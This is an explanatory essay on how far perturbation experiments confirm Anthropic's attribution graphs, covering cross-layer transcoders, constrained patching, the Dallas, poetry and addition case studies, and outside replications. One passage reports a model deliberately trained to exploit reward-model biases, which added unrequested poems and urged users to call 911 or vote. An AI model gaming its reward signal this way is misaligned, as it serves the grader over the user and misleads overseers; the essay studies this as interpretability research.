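# How far perturbation tests confirm Anthropic's attribution graphs

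## What an attribution graph claims and how a perturbation tests it

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model takes to reach its next word on one prompt. Anthropic presented the method in two papers published together in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method and tested it, mostly on a small 18-layer research model called 18L. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

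Both papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings. Developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, so researchers have to study what it learned afterwards. An attribution graph makes this easier by describing a more readable substitute for the model. To test whether the original model works the same way, Anthropic's researchers changed things inside it and observed the effects.

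### The model and its transcoder

18L and Claude 3.5 Haiku are both transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Layers read from the running list at each token position, called the residual stream, and add their results back into it. A typical layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately with a bank of neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

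Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, which makes them poor units for an explanation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) instead uses the units of a transcoder, a wider network trained to imitate an MLP layer with only a few units active at a time. These units are called features, and many of them stand for something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or the model being about to name a capital city.

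Anthropic's version is the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. (In a per-layer transcoder, or PLT, a feature writes only to the layer it reads from.) If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activities there are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}),$$

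where the encoder $W_{enc}$ holds the directions that the features read, and JumpReLU sets to zero anything below a threshold. The CLT then rebuilds the MLP output at layer $\ell$ from all features at that layer and before:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

The decoders $W_{dec}$ determine what each feature writes, with a separate decoder for each layer it writes to. Training minimises the squared gap between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$, summed over layers, plus a penalty that rises as features become more active. This objective does not require the CLT to get from input to output by the same route as the model. Ameisen and colleagues hoped that training on varied text and matching every layer, rather than just the final output, would push the CLT towards the model's route, but they said they could not guarantee it.

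Anthropic's largest CLT for 18L has 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and its error is 21.7%. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training CLTs, reports that about 70 to 80% of the variance is explained on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. That leaves 20 to 30% unexplained, so the Haiku error looks ordinary beside this later open work, if the two measures are as comparable as they seem.

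### Why matching outputs prove little

The replacement model is the underlying model with the CLT substituted for its MLP layers. Attention runs as before, but at each layer the summed output of the features replaces the MLP's output. The largest 18L replacement model picks the same most likely next token as 18L on 50% of test prompts. These prompts include only cases that 18L gets right with less than 80% confidence, a filter meant to exclude uninteresting ones. The 50% therefore measures agreement on moderately hard tokens, and agreement on ordinary text would presumably be higher.

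Matching the model's answer on half of prompts is far above chance, but it is far too low for explaining a particular answer, since on many prompts the substitute gives a different one. Errors compound because a small error at layer 3 changes the input to the features at layer 4, and the CLT wasn't trained on such inputs.

The authors therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. It keeps the CLT and makes two changes:

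- It fixes the attention patterns (how much each position takes from each earlier one) and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the model rescales the stream) at the values they had in the underlying model on that prompt.
- At every layer and token position it adds back the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's version.

The local replacement model matches the original model exactly, including its logits, because it outputs $\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y})$, which equals $y$ whatever $\hat{y}$ is. A CLT made of random noise would match just as exactly, so the match is no evidence that the features are the right ones.

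The corrections are also constants, so they stay the same when something upstream changes, whereas the MLP layers they correct would respond. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. A perturbation moves both models away from that point and so tests whether they work alike. Ameisen and colleagues call the degree to which the two respond in the same way "mechanistic faithfulness".

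Good reconstruction doesn't show that a graph has the right mechanism either. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which 18L should complete with "Denmark", a graph built from PLTs contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each passing the signal to the next. The CLT graph collapses them all into features at layer 1. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The CLT graph omits this loop. If the underlying model does contain it, the CLT graph misrepresents the mechanism, even if its final answer is right.

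Addition raises a similar worry. In a joint review, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other groups (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) cite outside evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show lookup tables, with features for particular combinations of digits. The researchers conclude that a transcoder can match a model on each prompt and still miss the structure of the model's representations.

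### What an edge means

An attribution graph maps the local replacement model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the most likely next tokens, and error nodes. An error node represents the correction added back at one layer and position. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backwards ends there.

An edge from a source $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the strength

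$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the activity of the source times the weight between the two. If the source is active at 2 and the weight is 0.5, the source adds 1 to the target's input. For two features the weight comes from

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell})^{T}\, J_{\ell}\, W_{enc,t}.$$

The residual stream and the frozen attention (together, the matrix $J_{\ell}$) carry forward what the source writes at each layer before the target's. The edge weight measures how much of this lies along the direction that the target reads. Because attention and normalisation are frozen, these contributions add up, so a feature's incoming edges sum to its total input before the threshold. The graph therefore fully explains how active that feature is *in the local replacement model*.

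Because attention is frozen, the graph can show that information came from the token "Dallas" but not why the model attended to that token.

A full graph can have millions of edges even on a short prompt. Anthropic's researchers prune it by influence, the summed strength of all paths from a node to the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. They then group by hand the features that seem to do the same job on that prompt into "supernodes". On "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin", the simplified diagram runs from a "Dallas" supernode to "Texas", then to "say Austin", and finally to the output token, with a "capital" supernode also feeding into the path. The diagram describes how the substitute reaches the answer, but it is still a hypothesis about how Haiku does.

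### Constrained patching, step by step

The authors test such hypotheses in the underlying model, with the CLT serving only to define what to change and what to measure. Their standard procedure is constrained patching, which takes two runs of the model:

1. Run the underlying model on the prompt and record every MLP output and attention pattern.
2. Choose the features to change (usually a whole supernode), a steering factor and a range of layers. The steering factor multiplies each feature's original activity, so 0 removes the feature and −1 reverses it.
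3. Run the model again. Within the range, set each MLP output to its recorded value plus the change in what the chosen features write there. With steering factor $M$ that change is $(M-1)$ times the original contribution; a factor of −1 therefore subtracts the contribution twice.
4. After the range, let the remaining MLP layers compute as usual from whatever now reaches them. Attention patterns stay at their recorded values throughout.
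5. Measure the downstream features and the probabilities of the next tokens, and compare the changes with the graph.

Holding the MLP outputs fixed avoids the double counting that could occur if the change were simply added at every layer. Suppose a layer-1 feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the underlying model, part of layer 3's output may be a consequence of layer 2's. If we change both by hand and also let layer 3 react to layer 2, we count that part twice. An alternative called iterative patching recomputes the features inside the range and so keeps their reactions, but it has to encode and decode repeatedly, and errors cascade. Anthropic's researchers consider it the less precise check on an edge.

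Step 2 leaves many choices to the experimenter. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of steering factors somewhat ad hoc. Removing a feature often does too little to change the output, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They also typically try several layer ranges and keep the one with the largest effect, so the size of an effect is weaker evidence than its direction. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the Dallas test on Google's small Gemma-2 model with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs. They multiplied the Texas features by −4, set features for California to 10 times their original value, and patched layers 16 to 21, late enough for every changed feature to have an effect.

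### Which agreements are informative

In a simple attribution graph, feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C raises the probability of token X. For the Dallas prompt, these would be "Dallas", "Texas", "say Austin" and "Austin". In an example with invented numbers, A is in layer 1, B in layer 5 and C in layer 9, and the experimenters reverse A over layers 1 to 4. A's edge to B is 1.0, and B's total input is 1.4. Reversing A changes its contribution to −1.0, so B's input drops to −0.6 and B becomes inactive, as the graph predicts.

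The result could hardly have been different, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. The edge from A to B came from multiplying A's decoders, the frozen attention and B's encoder. The experiment inserts the same decoders with the sign flipped, sends them through the same frozen attention and reads the result with the same encoder. Every MLP layer that might have interfered is inside the range, so its output is held fixed. The CLT made of random noise would pass this test too. Ameisen and colleagues say the effect on B comes "for free". In general, a perturbation test is almost certain to agree with the graph on a direct effect, and agreement is guaranteed if the range extends to B's layer. If the range had stopped at layer 2, the MLPs in layers 3 and 4 could have reacted, and the result might have differed from the graph's prediction.

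From layer 5 onwards, the model's own MLPs are running again. They consist of neurons, with no unit for B, and those neurons now receive a slightly different residual stream. The graph implies that their output will change in the way B's decoders specify, so that C falls and X becomes less likely. Lindsey and colleagues name two ways such predictions can fail. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm the effect, or the indirect path may not exist in the underlying model. The second could happen if B is a good predictor of what later MLPs write, but the model computes that output from something else.

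If the graph has a direct edge from A to C, part of any fall in C also follows automatically from that edge. Extending the perturbation's range from layer 4 to layer 8 holds every MLP that could carry B's effect to C at its precomputed value. C will still change if A writes to it directly, and the change will match the direct edge perfectly, but it will no longer depend on B. A report that suppressing A lowered C is therefore hard to interpret without the layer range.

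In all the Haiku case studies, the authors fixed their feature labels and supernodes before measuring any perturbation, so they could not redraw the groups to suit the results.

Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important validation, since outputs are easy to interpret and free of these artefacts. That seems right, provided the range leaves some MLP layers free to respond. But an output can fall for more than one reason. The Dallas graph also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas", so a drop in "Austin" after suppressing "Dallas" could come through the shortcut or through "Texas". Testing whether the Texas step matters requires perturbing "Texas" itself.

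## Perturbations in the hand-picked case studies

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, two paths meet at "say Austin". One runs from "Dallas" through "Texas", and the other runs from "capital" through "say a capital", a supernode that promotes naming a capital city. If Claude 3.5 Haiku works this way, suppressing "Dallas" should lower "Texas" and "say Austin" but leave "say a capital" unchanged. Suppressing "capital" should lower "say a capital" and "say Austin" but leave "Texas" unchanged.

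Lindsey and colleagues set each supernode in turn to a negative multiple of its original activity, and Haiku's answers changed accordingly. It named other state capitals when they suppressed "Dallas" and gave words that aren't capitals when they suppressed "say a capital".

The fall in "Texas" is almost guaranteed because "Dallas" has a direct edge to it. Swapping one state for another is a harder test. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* takes "California" features from a second graph, made for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Activating these features in the Dallas prompt while suppressing "Texas" made Haiku answer "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", and the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" was still available, so the state step must contribute substantially to the answer. Other swaps also worked, but those whose new features represented something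 other than a US state needed a stronger injection. The paper suggests that such features fit less naturally into the circuit.

In the poetry case, Haiku was given a first line ending in "grab it" and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise the second line and choose a word that fit both the rhyme and the meaning only at the end. The graph instead showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Changing those features at the line break should therefore change the last word of that line.

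To check this, Anthropic's researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature from another poem, trying one token position at a time. Only the line break had an effect. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words in the middle of the line, which now led up to "habit". When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

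The 70% success rate shows that these features strongly influence how a line ends. It doesn't show that Haiku plans 70% of its rhymes, and the researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. The injection often overrode the rhyme, as when a line ending in "light" was paired with one ending in "green". One of the published success cases for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the 70% may be slightly too high. The result about position seems to be better evidence of planning, because an injection that merely made "green" more likely in general should also have worked near the end of the line.

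In a medical case, the graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and weaker ones for gallbladder and bile duct disease. Haiku suggested asking the patient about visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, it instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of the alternative diagnosis.

Another case used a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models (models that score answers during training). The model often added a poem about the task, a habit its training had never directly taught. Suppressing the features for the biases cut the frequency of these poems from about 48% to 12%. Of 50 completions sampled for a question about law schools, 42% told the user to call 911 and 56% urged voting. With the features suppressed, these shares fell to 6% and 0%. When asked for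 the best soup ingredient, the model answered "chocolate". The graph gave the bias features only a weak role in that answer, but suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". Either the graph understated their role or the two answers were already close in probability.

### Results that fit only in part

For "36+59=", Haiku's graph has one path for the sum's last digit and another for its rough size. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 ("_6") and in 9 ("_9") activate a lookup feature for that pair, which activates "sum ends in 5". The size path gives a value near 92, and the two paths together give 95.

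Ameisen and colleagues reversed each supernode with a steering factor of −1. Reversing "_6" suppressed the last-digit path, left the size path mostly intact, and made Haiku confidently answer 98. That answer has the right tens digit, and its last digit is the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, reversing "_9" should give 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but it gave 91. They warn against reading much into such numerology.

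The graph implies that the last digit will be wrong but the approximate size will be right. Both 98 and 91 fit that, so the 91 isn't really a failure of the graph. It contradicts only an additional explanation of which wrong digit should appear, which would have looked very convincing if the testing had stopped at 98.

A list of journal citations provided a better test of the same lookup feature, which helped Haiku predict the year 1995 there. The volume number was 36, and the year before the journal's founding ended in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "_6 + _9" features with "_9 + _9" ones, the prediction changed to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. Suppressing the lookup feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but its effect through the sum features was strong enough to change the prediction. The test procedure doesn't guarantee this indirect effect.

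The evidence on how Haiku recognises what it doesn't know is more mixed. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku says it can't find any record of him. Asked about Michael Jordan, it says basketball. According to the graphs, "can't answer" features are on by default and "unknown name" features promote them, while "known answer" features hold them down. Three perturbations tested this:

- Activating "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.
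- Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical".
- Activating "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not make Haiku decline to answer.

The third result could be consistent with the graph, since "known answer" features are still active on the Jordan prompt and may outweigh the injected ones. But if the graph's edge strengths were reliable, we could use them to predict which features would have the stronger effect. Lindsey and colleagues also needed strengths far above the features' original activity to get interesting effects here, and they conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

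The strength of the intervention also matters in the acronym case. The small model 18L completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its graph includes supernodes for separate letters, such as "say D_" and "say _A", and Ameisen and colleagues expected that suppressing either would make "DAG" less likely. Reversing "say _A" at a factor of −1 had only a minor effect, but a factor of −5 had a visible one. They note that "say _A" contains one feature while "say D_" contains six, and that "say _A" acts on the output through another supernode, "say DA_". Both facts are in the graph, so a careful reader could have predicted a small effect at −1.

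Turning antonyms into synonyms took an even larger intervention. Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, apparently using shared features to represent the idea of an antonym. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and injected synonym features taken from an English prompt, which should make Haiku produce a synonym in whichever language it was using. It did, but they injected the features at 6 times their activity on the synonym prompt, and the switch required about 4 times. This threshold was similar in all three languages, which would be odd if the injection were simply disrupting the model.

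Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the perturbations need large steering factors because they capture the mechanisms incompletely. Constrained patching changes a feature's output only within the chosen layers, and a single feature often does only part of a job in the model. A large steering factor would make up for what the perturbation misses. But a large factor is also compatible with another possibility, that the graph overstates what the feature does and the size of the perturbation produces the rest of the effect.

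### When the model changes where it attends

Some of the trouble comes from frozen attention. If a feature works by changing where the model attends, the graph omits that effect, and the standard perturbation cannot reveal the omission. In one case, switching off a group of features had opposite effects on whether Haiku refused, depending on whether attention was frozen or allowed to change.

The antonym circuit also has this problem. Antonym features seem to act on "large" partly by changing what the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) attend to. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a kind of counterexample to their method. It may also partly explain why the synonym swap had to be so strong, though nobody seems to have checked.

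Anthropic's researchers responded four months later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained attention patterns in terms of features. Before normalisation, a head's score for attending from a query position $q$ to a key position $k$ is

$$x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ holds the head's weights. If each stream is a sum of feature activities $a_i$ times feature directions $v_i$, plus a bias and an error, the score splits into terms of the form

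$$a_i\, a_j\, v_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, v_j.$$

Each such term gives the contribution of one pair of features. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge of a graph. To keep this manageable, they replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the residual stream as sparse features, at every layer. As a result, edges through the MLP layers are no longer linear. The method also explains attention scores rather than the final attention pattern, in which a higher score for one position reduces the attention given to the others.

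Kamath and colleagues used this method to support two hypotheses that the original graphs could not test. One was that certain heads turn a concept into its opposite. In the French antonym prompt, a limited set of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side of those heads made Haiku replace "grand" with words such as "faible" (weak). The other hypothesis concerned multiple-choice questions. They found heads that attend to "correct answer" features, and could shift Haiku's choice by suppressing these features on the right option and injecting them on a wrong one. Error nodes still hide much of how Haiku works out which option is correct.

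The researchers also studied how Haiku completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally". The relevant heads search for names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Removing the aunt-and-uncle features from what these heads could match stopped the copying, and Haiku fell back on generic aunt names. This required steering roughly 3 to 10% of heads, but fewer than half as many when the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones fail. If so, freezing attention can make a perturbation look more powerful than it would be if attention could change. This concern applies to nearly all of the original case studies.

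Anthropic's researchers expected Haiku to check "The color of a banana is yellow?" by first working out the colour of a banana and then comparing, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some heads respond when the colour and the fruit match, and others when they clash. Swapping "yellow" for "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No", even at moderate strengths. This result is reassuring because it shows that the method can overturn its users' expectations.

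### How much freedom the researchers had

Lindsey and colleagues say that these published cases are successes and a biased sample. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure measures how often they learned something from a graph, not how often a perturbation then confirmed it.

Neither of the March 2025 papers reports how many perturbations the researchers tried or what share came out as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues say they could typically confirm the effects they expected, but call this validation "very coarse", since they mostly changed several features at once and checked the direction of the effect. Lindsey and colleagues tried to run their perturbations only after settling on a case. That lowers the risk that they dropped cases because perturbations failed, but they did not preregister their hypotheses.

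The authors also chose steering factors and layer ranges by trial within each case. Some choice of range is unavoidable. For example, the "Analytics" features in the acronym case act mainly through supernodes in layers 13 and beyond, so a range that covers those layers blocks the effect under test. But keeping the range with the largest effect also makes a chance result more likely to be selected. If strength and range can be chosen freely, suppressing almost any large group of features could probably make the original answer less likely.

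This freedom explains "Sacramento" much less well. There are many wrong answers, and increasing the strength doesn't steer a model towards a particular one. The researchers had already fixed their groupings, so they couldn't pick features to suit the answer either. Still, tuning random features just as extensively would show what tuning alone can achieve.

### Repeats by other researchers

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, made this comparison on Google's Gemma-2-2B. Their software groups features by how they respond to a few related prompts. For a pair of states such as Indiana and Minnesota, they suppressed the first state's groups, amplified the second's, and checked whether the model gave the second state's capital. They let attention vary. As a control, they drew the same number of random features from the same layers, excluding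 any in a relevant group.

| Question | Pairs | Redirected by labelled groups | Redirected by random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These counts are generous, because a pair counts as a success if any of seven combinations of groups works after a search over strengths. But Birardi and Paulo gave the random features a similar search and took the best of three draws, and those features still almost never produced the target capital, so tuning can't explain the capitals result. The lower rates for products and paintings are a reason not to generalise from Dallas, although Birardi and Paulo can't say whether their grouping, the graphs or the transcoder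 caused them.

They also compared their automatic groups with human-labeled ones, which existed only for the Dallas graph. With Austin as the target and the 49 other states as starting points, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times, the human-labeled ones 38 times and random features never. Choosing the features with the most influence in the graph succeeded at most 6 times, even with about 100 features, so knowing what the features represent evidently helps a lot.

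In three of the four domains, perturbing random features lowered the original answer more than perturbing the labelled groups did. A drop in the original answer is therefore weak evidence on its own, and this applies to many of Anthropic's suppression results. Swaps that produce a specific new answer are much stronger evidence.

Hanna and colleagues had already repeated the California swap on Gemma-2 with the *circuit-tracer* library. The swap lowered "Austin", the original top answer, from 44% to 9% and put "Sacramento" first at 30%. When they suppressed "Spanish" features while the model was continuing a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, it switched to English. Three of the four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation, so this is better evidence that the result carries over to another model than that outsiders can reproduce it.

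Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of transcoders to trace the capitals task on 50 questions. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups matching the ones in Anthropic's graph. Steering any group except "state" changed the top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made the model answer with the capitals of other states.

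Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. Arora and colleagues chose the neurons by hand and set the strength of the change to suit each group, so they had much the same freedom as Anthropic's researchers. But their result can't be an artefact of a transcoder, and it makes the two-step account of this task considerably more believable.

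Rhyme planning has been reproduced less clearly in open models. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, who both worked on *circuit-tracer*, traced couplets in the Qwen3 family in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). The larger models have a recognisable rhyming circuit, but they plan little when they start the second line and activate features for the end of the line only when they are close to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma2 9B for words rhyming with "night" that is also active at the line break, where a plan would be useful, but a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active there.

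Size may explain part of the difference. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict the rhyming word. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, probes at the line break clearly outperformed probes at later positions only in the largest model. None of this contradicts the finding about Haiku, but it suggests that only some language models plan rhymes at the line break.

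*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) examines the poetry perturbation using open models and open CLTs. It notes that Lindsey and colleagues documented no steering strength for the test of token positions. In the paper's own tests, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25, and replacing one injected feature changed the measured effect from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. The size of the effect varied by six orders of magnitude across CLTs. Given this variation, the size of an effect in a poetry perturbation reflects the transcoder and the chosen feature more than how the model plans.

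## Measurements across many features

The case studies tested steps that the researchers found interesting. A pruned graph still contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and each edge implies a prediction about the effect of a perturbation. In an appendix to *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues ran three tests that covered many of these predictions. In two of them, they removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. In the third, they applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the underlying model and compared the responses.

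### Influence and the effect on the answer

To calculate a feature's influence, the total strength of all its paths to the output, the researchers start from a matrix $A$ of edge strengths, with one row per target and one column per source. They take absolute values (or set negative edges to zero) and rescale each row to sum to 1, so that each entry is the share of the target's input that the source supplies. $A^2$ then holds the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix is

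$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose feature P supplies 0.5 of Q's input and 0.2 of R's, and Q supplies the other 0.8 of R's. The direct path from P to R has strength 0.2 and the path through Q has strength 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so P's influence on R is 0.6. If Q inhibits R, the net effect is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, but the influence is still 0.6 because it is calculated from absolute values.

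The researchers measure a feature's influence on the answer by averaging its influence on the most likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. They use this number to prune the graphs, so if it didn't reflect what matters in the underlying model, the graphs would leave out the wrong features.

Influence also measures how much of an answer a graph leaves unexplained. For "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence in the CLT graph comes from the prompt's tokens, compared with 37% in the PLT graph. The rest in each graph comes from error nodes.

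In the first test, Ameisen and colleagues set each feature to zero in the underlying model (an "ablation") and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities of token $x$ in the two runs. It is zero if nothing changes. If $P$ is the original run and "Austin" falls from 80% to 50%, with a single alternative taking up the difference, it is about 0.19.

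The researchers compared three predictors of the measured change: the feature's original activity, its direct edge to the output, and its influence. Influence correlated best with the change, followed by the direct edge and then activity.

Influence made better predictions than the direct edge, and this difference is the informative result. Direct effects are almost certain to show up, so direct edges were bound to do fairly well. Influence mainly adds the multi-step paths, and if those paths existed only in the transcoder, I would expect including them to make the predictions worse.

 

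The test correlated logarithms, so a predictor that was ten times too large for every feature would still have scored perfectly. KL divergence also doesn't distinguish a perturbation that makes the answer more likely from one that makes it less likely. The 20 prompts are a small sample, even though they contain many features. A ten-token prompt has nearly 900 active features in 18L, but they all come from one sentence and many belong to the same mechanism.

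### Effects of one feature on another

The second test applied the same idea to pairs of features. The researchers removed each source feature in turn and measured how much the activity of each downstream target feature changed, as a fraction of its original activity. They then compared the size of the change with the source's influence on the target. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was 0.72 over the 20 prompts, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relation. In three example plots, few pairs combined a large influence with no effect, or a small influence with a large effect.

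The result could have been much worse if features that were inactive at first had switched on and made up for the loss. An attribution graph normally has no nodes for inactive features, so it wouldn't usually show this compensation. Evidently, the compensation doesn't outweigh most of the effects.

A correlation of 0.72 still allows considerable error. Influence has no sign, so the researchers also dropped the sign of the measured effect. A source can therefore count as a success even if the graph shows it exciting a target that it actually inhibits. The correlation also compares only the order of the values, not their sizes. If three sources have influences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and removing them changes the target by 0.001, 0.5 and 0.9, the correlation is a perfect 1.

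The choice of layers to patch also affects the measured agreement. The researchers patched the source's own layer and the next two, a choice they call arbitrary. For a source in layer 5, the patch fixes the MLP outputs of layers 5, 6 and 7. Targets in layers 6, 7 and 8 can then show only the direct effect, so the procedure guarantees some of the agreement between nearby features. Measuring how much would require a separate correlation for distant targets.

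The same patch can also lower the correlation. If P, Q and R from the earlier example are in layers 5, 6 and 7, the patch blocks the path through Q, so removing P can show only its direct influence on R, which is 0.2, rather than the full 0.6. The figure of 0.72 could therefore overstate or understate the agreement.

Researchers already knew that details like these can change a result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined published circuits, which are parts of a model thought to carry out a particular task. The usual test disables everything outside the circuit and measures how well the circuit performs alone. The best-known circuit completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave milk to" with "Mary". Its discoverers had reported a score of 87% after disabling the attention heads outside it.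 When Miller and colleagues instead disabled the connections outside it, the average score was close to 150%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays scored zero when they replaced the activity outside it with activity from another prompt instead of with an average.

These scores measure whether part of a model can perform a task on its own, while Anthropic measured whether a graph predicts the effects of a change. But Anthropic's researchers also had to choose what to replace a feature with and over which layers, and different choices might have given a result far from 0.72. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, leaves researchers fewer such choices by fixing the models, the inputs for interventions and the definitions of the metrics.

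### Comparing the two models directly

For the third test, Ameisen and colleagues ran the local replacement model itself instead of using influence, which summarizes the graph. They perturbed it and the underlying model in the same way at a single token position, with attention frozen in both. At each later layer, they subtracted each model's unperturbed activations from its perturbed ones and compared the two models' changes.

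The researchers tried three kinds of perturbation. They changed an upstream feature, which they believe comes closest to the activity the model normally produces. They added the direction that a feature's encoder reads, to which the replacement model is most sensitive. They also added random directions, which may fall where the model is fairly inactive.

They used two measures. If $u$ is the change in the replacement model and $v$ the change in the underlying model, these are

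$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}, \qquad \text{normalised error} = \frac{\|u - v\|^2}{\|v\|^2}.$$

Cosine similarity depends only on direction, while the normalised error also depends on size. A predicted change that is three times too large, $u = 3v$, has a cosine of 1 but an error of 4. Predicting no change gives an error of 1, so a prediction with exactly the right direction can have a larger error than a prediction of no change.

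One layer after the disturbance, the cosine was about 0.8 and the normalised error about 0.4. A predicted change of the right length but 37 degrees off in direction would give both numbers. This suggests that the predicted size is still about right at that distance, although the reading is rough because the figures are averages. The 0.8 is at the favourable end of the results for the largest 18L transcoder, whose cosine was around 0.6 to 0.8 across different layers and kinds of disturbance.

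Discrepancies compound from layer to layer. The predicted direction gradually becomes less accurate, but the predicted size can be far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. For example, if the residual stream has length 10 and a disturbance adds another 10 in the same direction, the underlying model divides by the new length, so its next layer receives the same input as before. The local replacement model still divides by the old length, so its next layer receives twice that input.

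In 18L, larger CLTs had lower reconstruction error and more interpretable features, but they predicted the direction of changes slightly less accurately and made larger errors in predicting their size. Better reconstruction is therefore not evidence that a transcoder responds more like the model.

PLTs predicted the direction of changes about as well as CLTs did, which is a little surprising given that the CLT collapses repeated steps. To compare size fairly, the researchers scaled each disturbance of a layer-5 feature so that layer 6 changed by a constant proportion. PLTs then had the lower error one layer later, but errors in the largest PLT built up slightly faster over several layers. The CLT's shorter paths may explain the faster buildup in the PLT. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from input to output has 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph.

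### Why the case studies looked better

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decay seems at odds with their successful case studies, where changing a feature in the middle of the model often had the predicted effect on the answer many layers later. Differences in how the two kinds of test were designed could explain much of the discrepancy.

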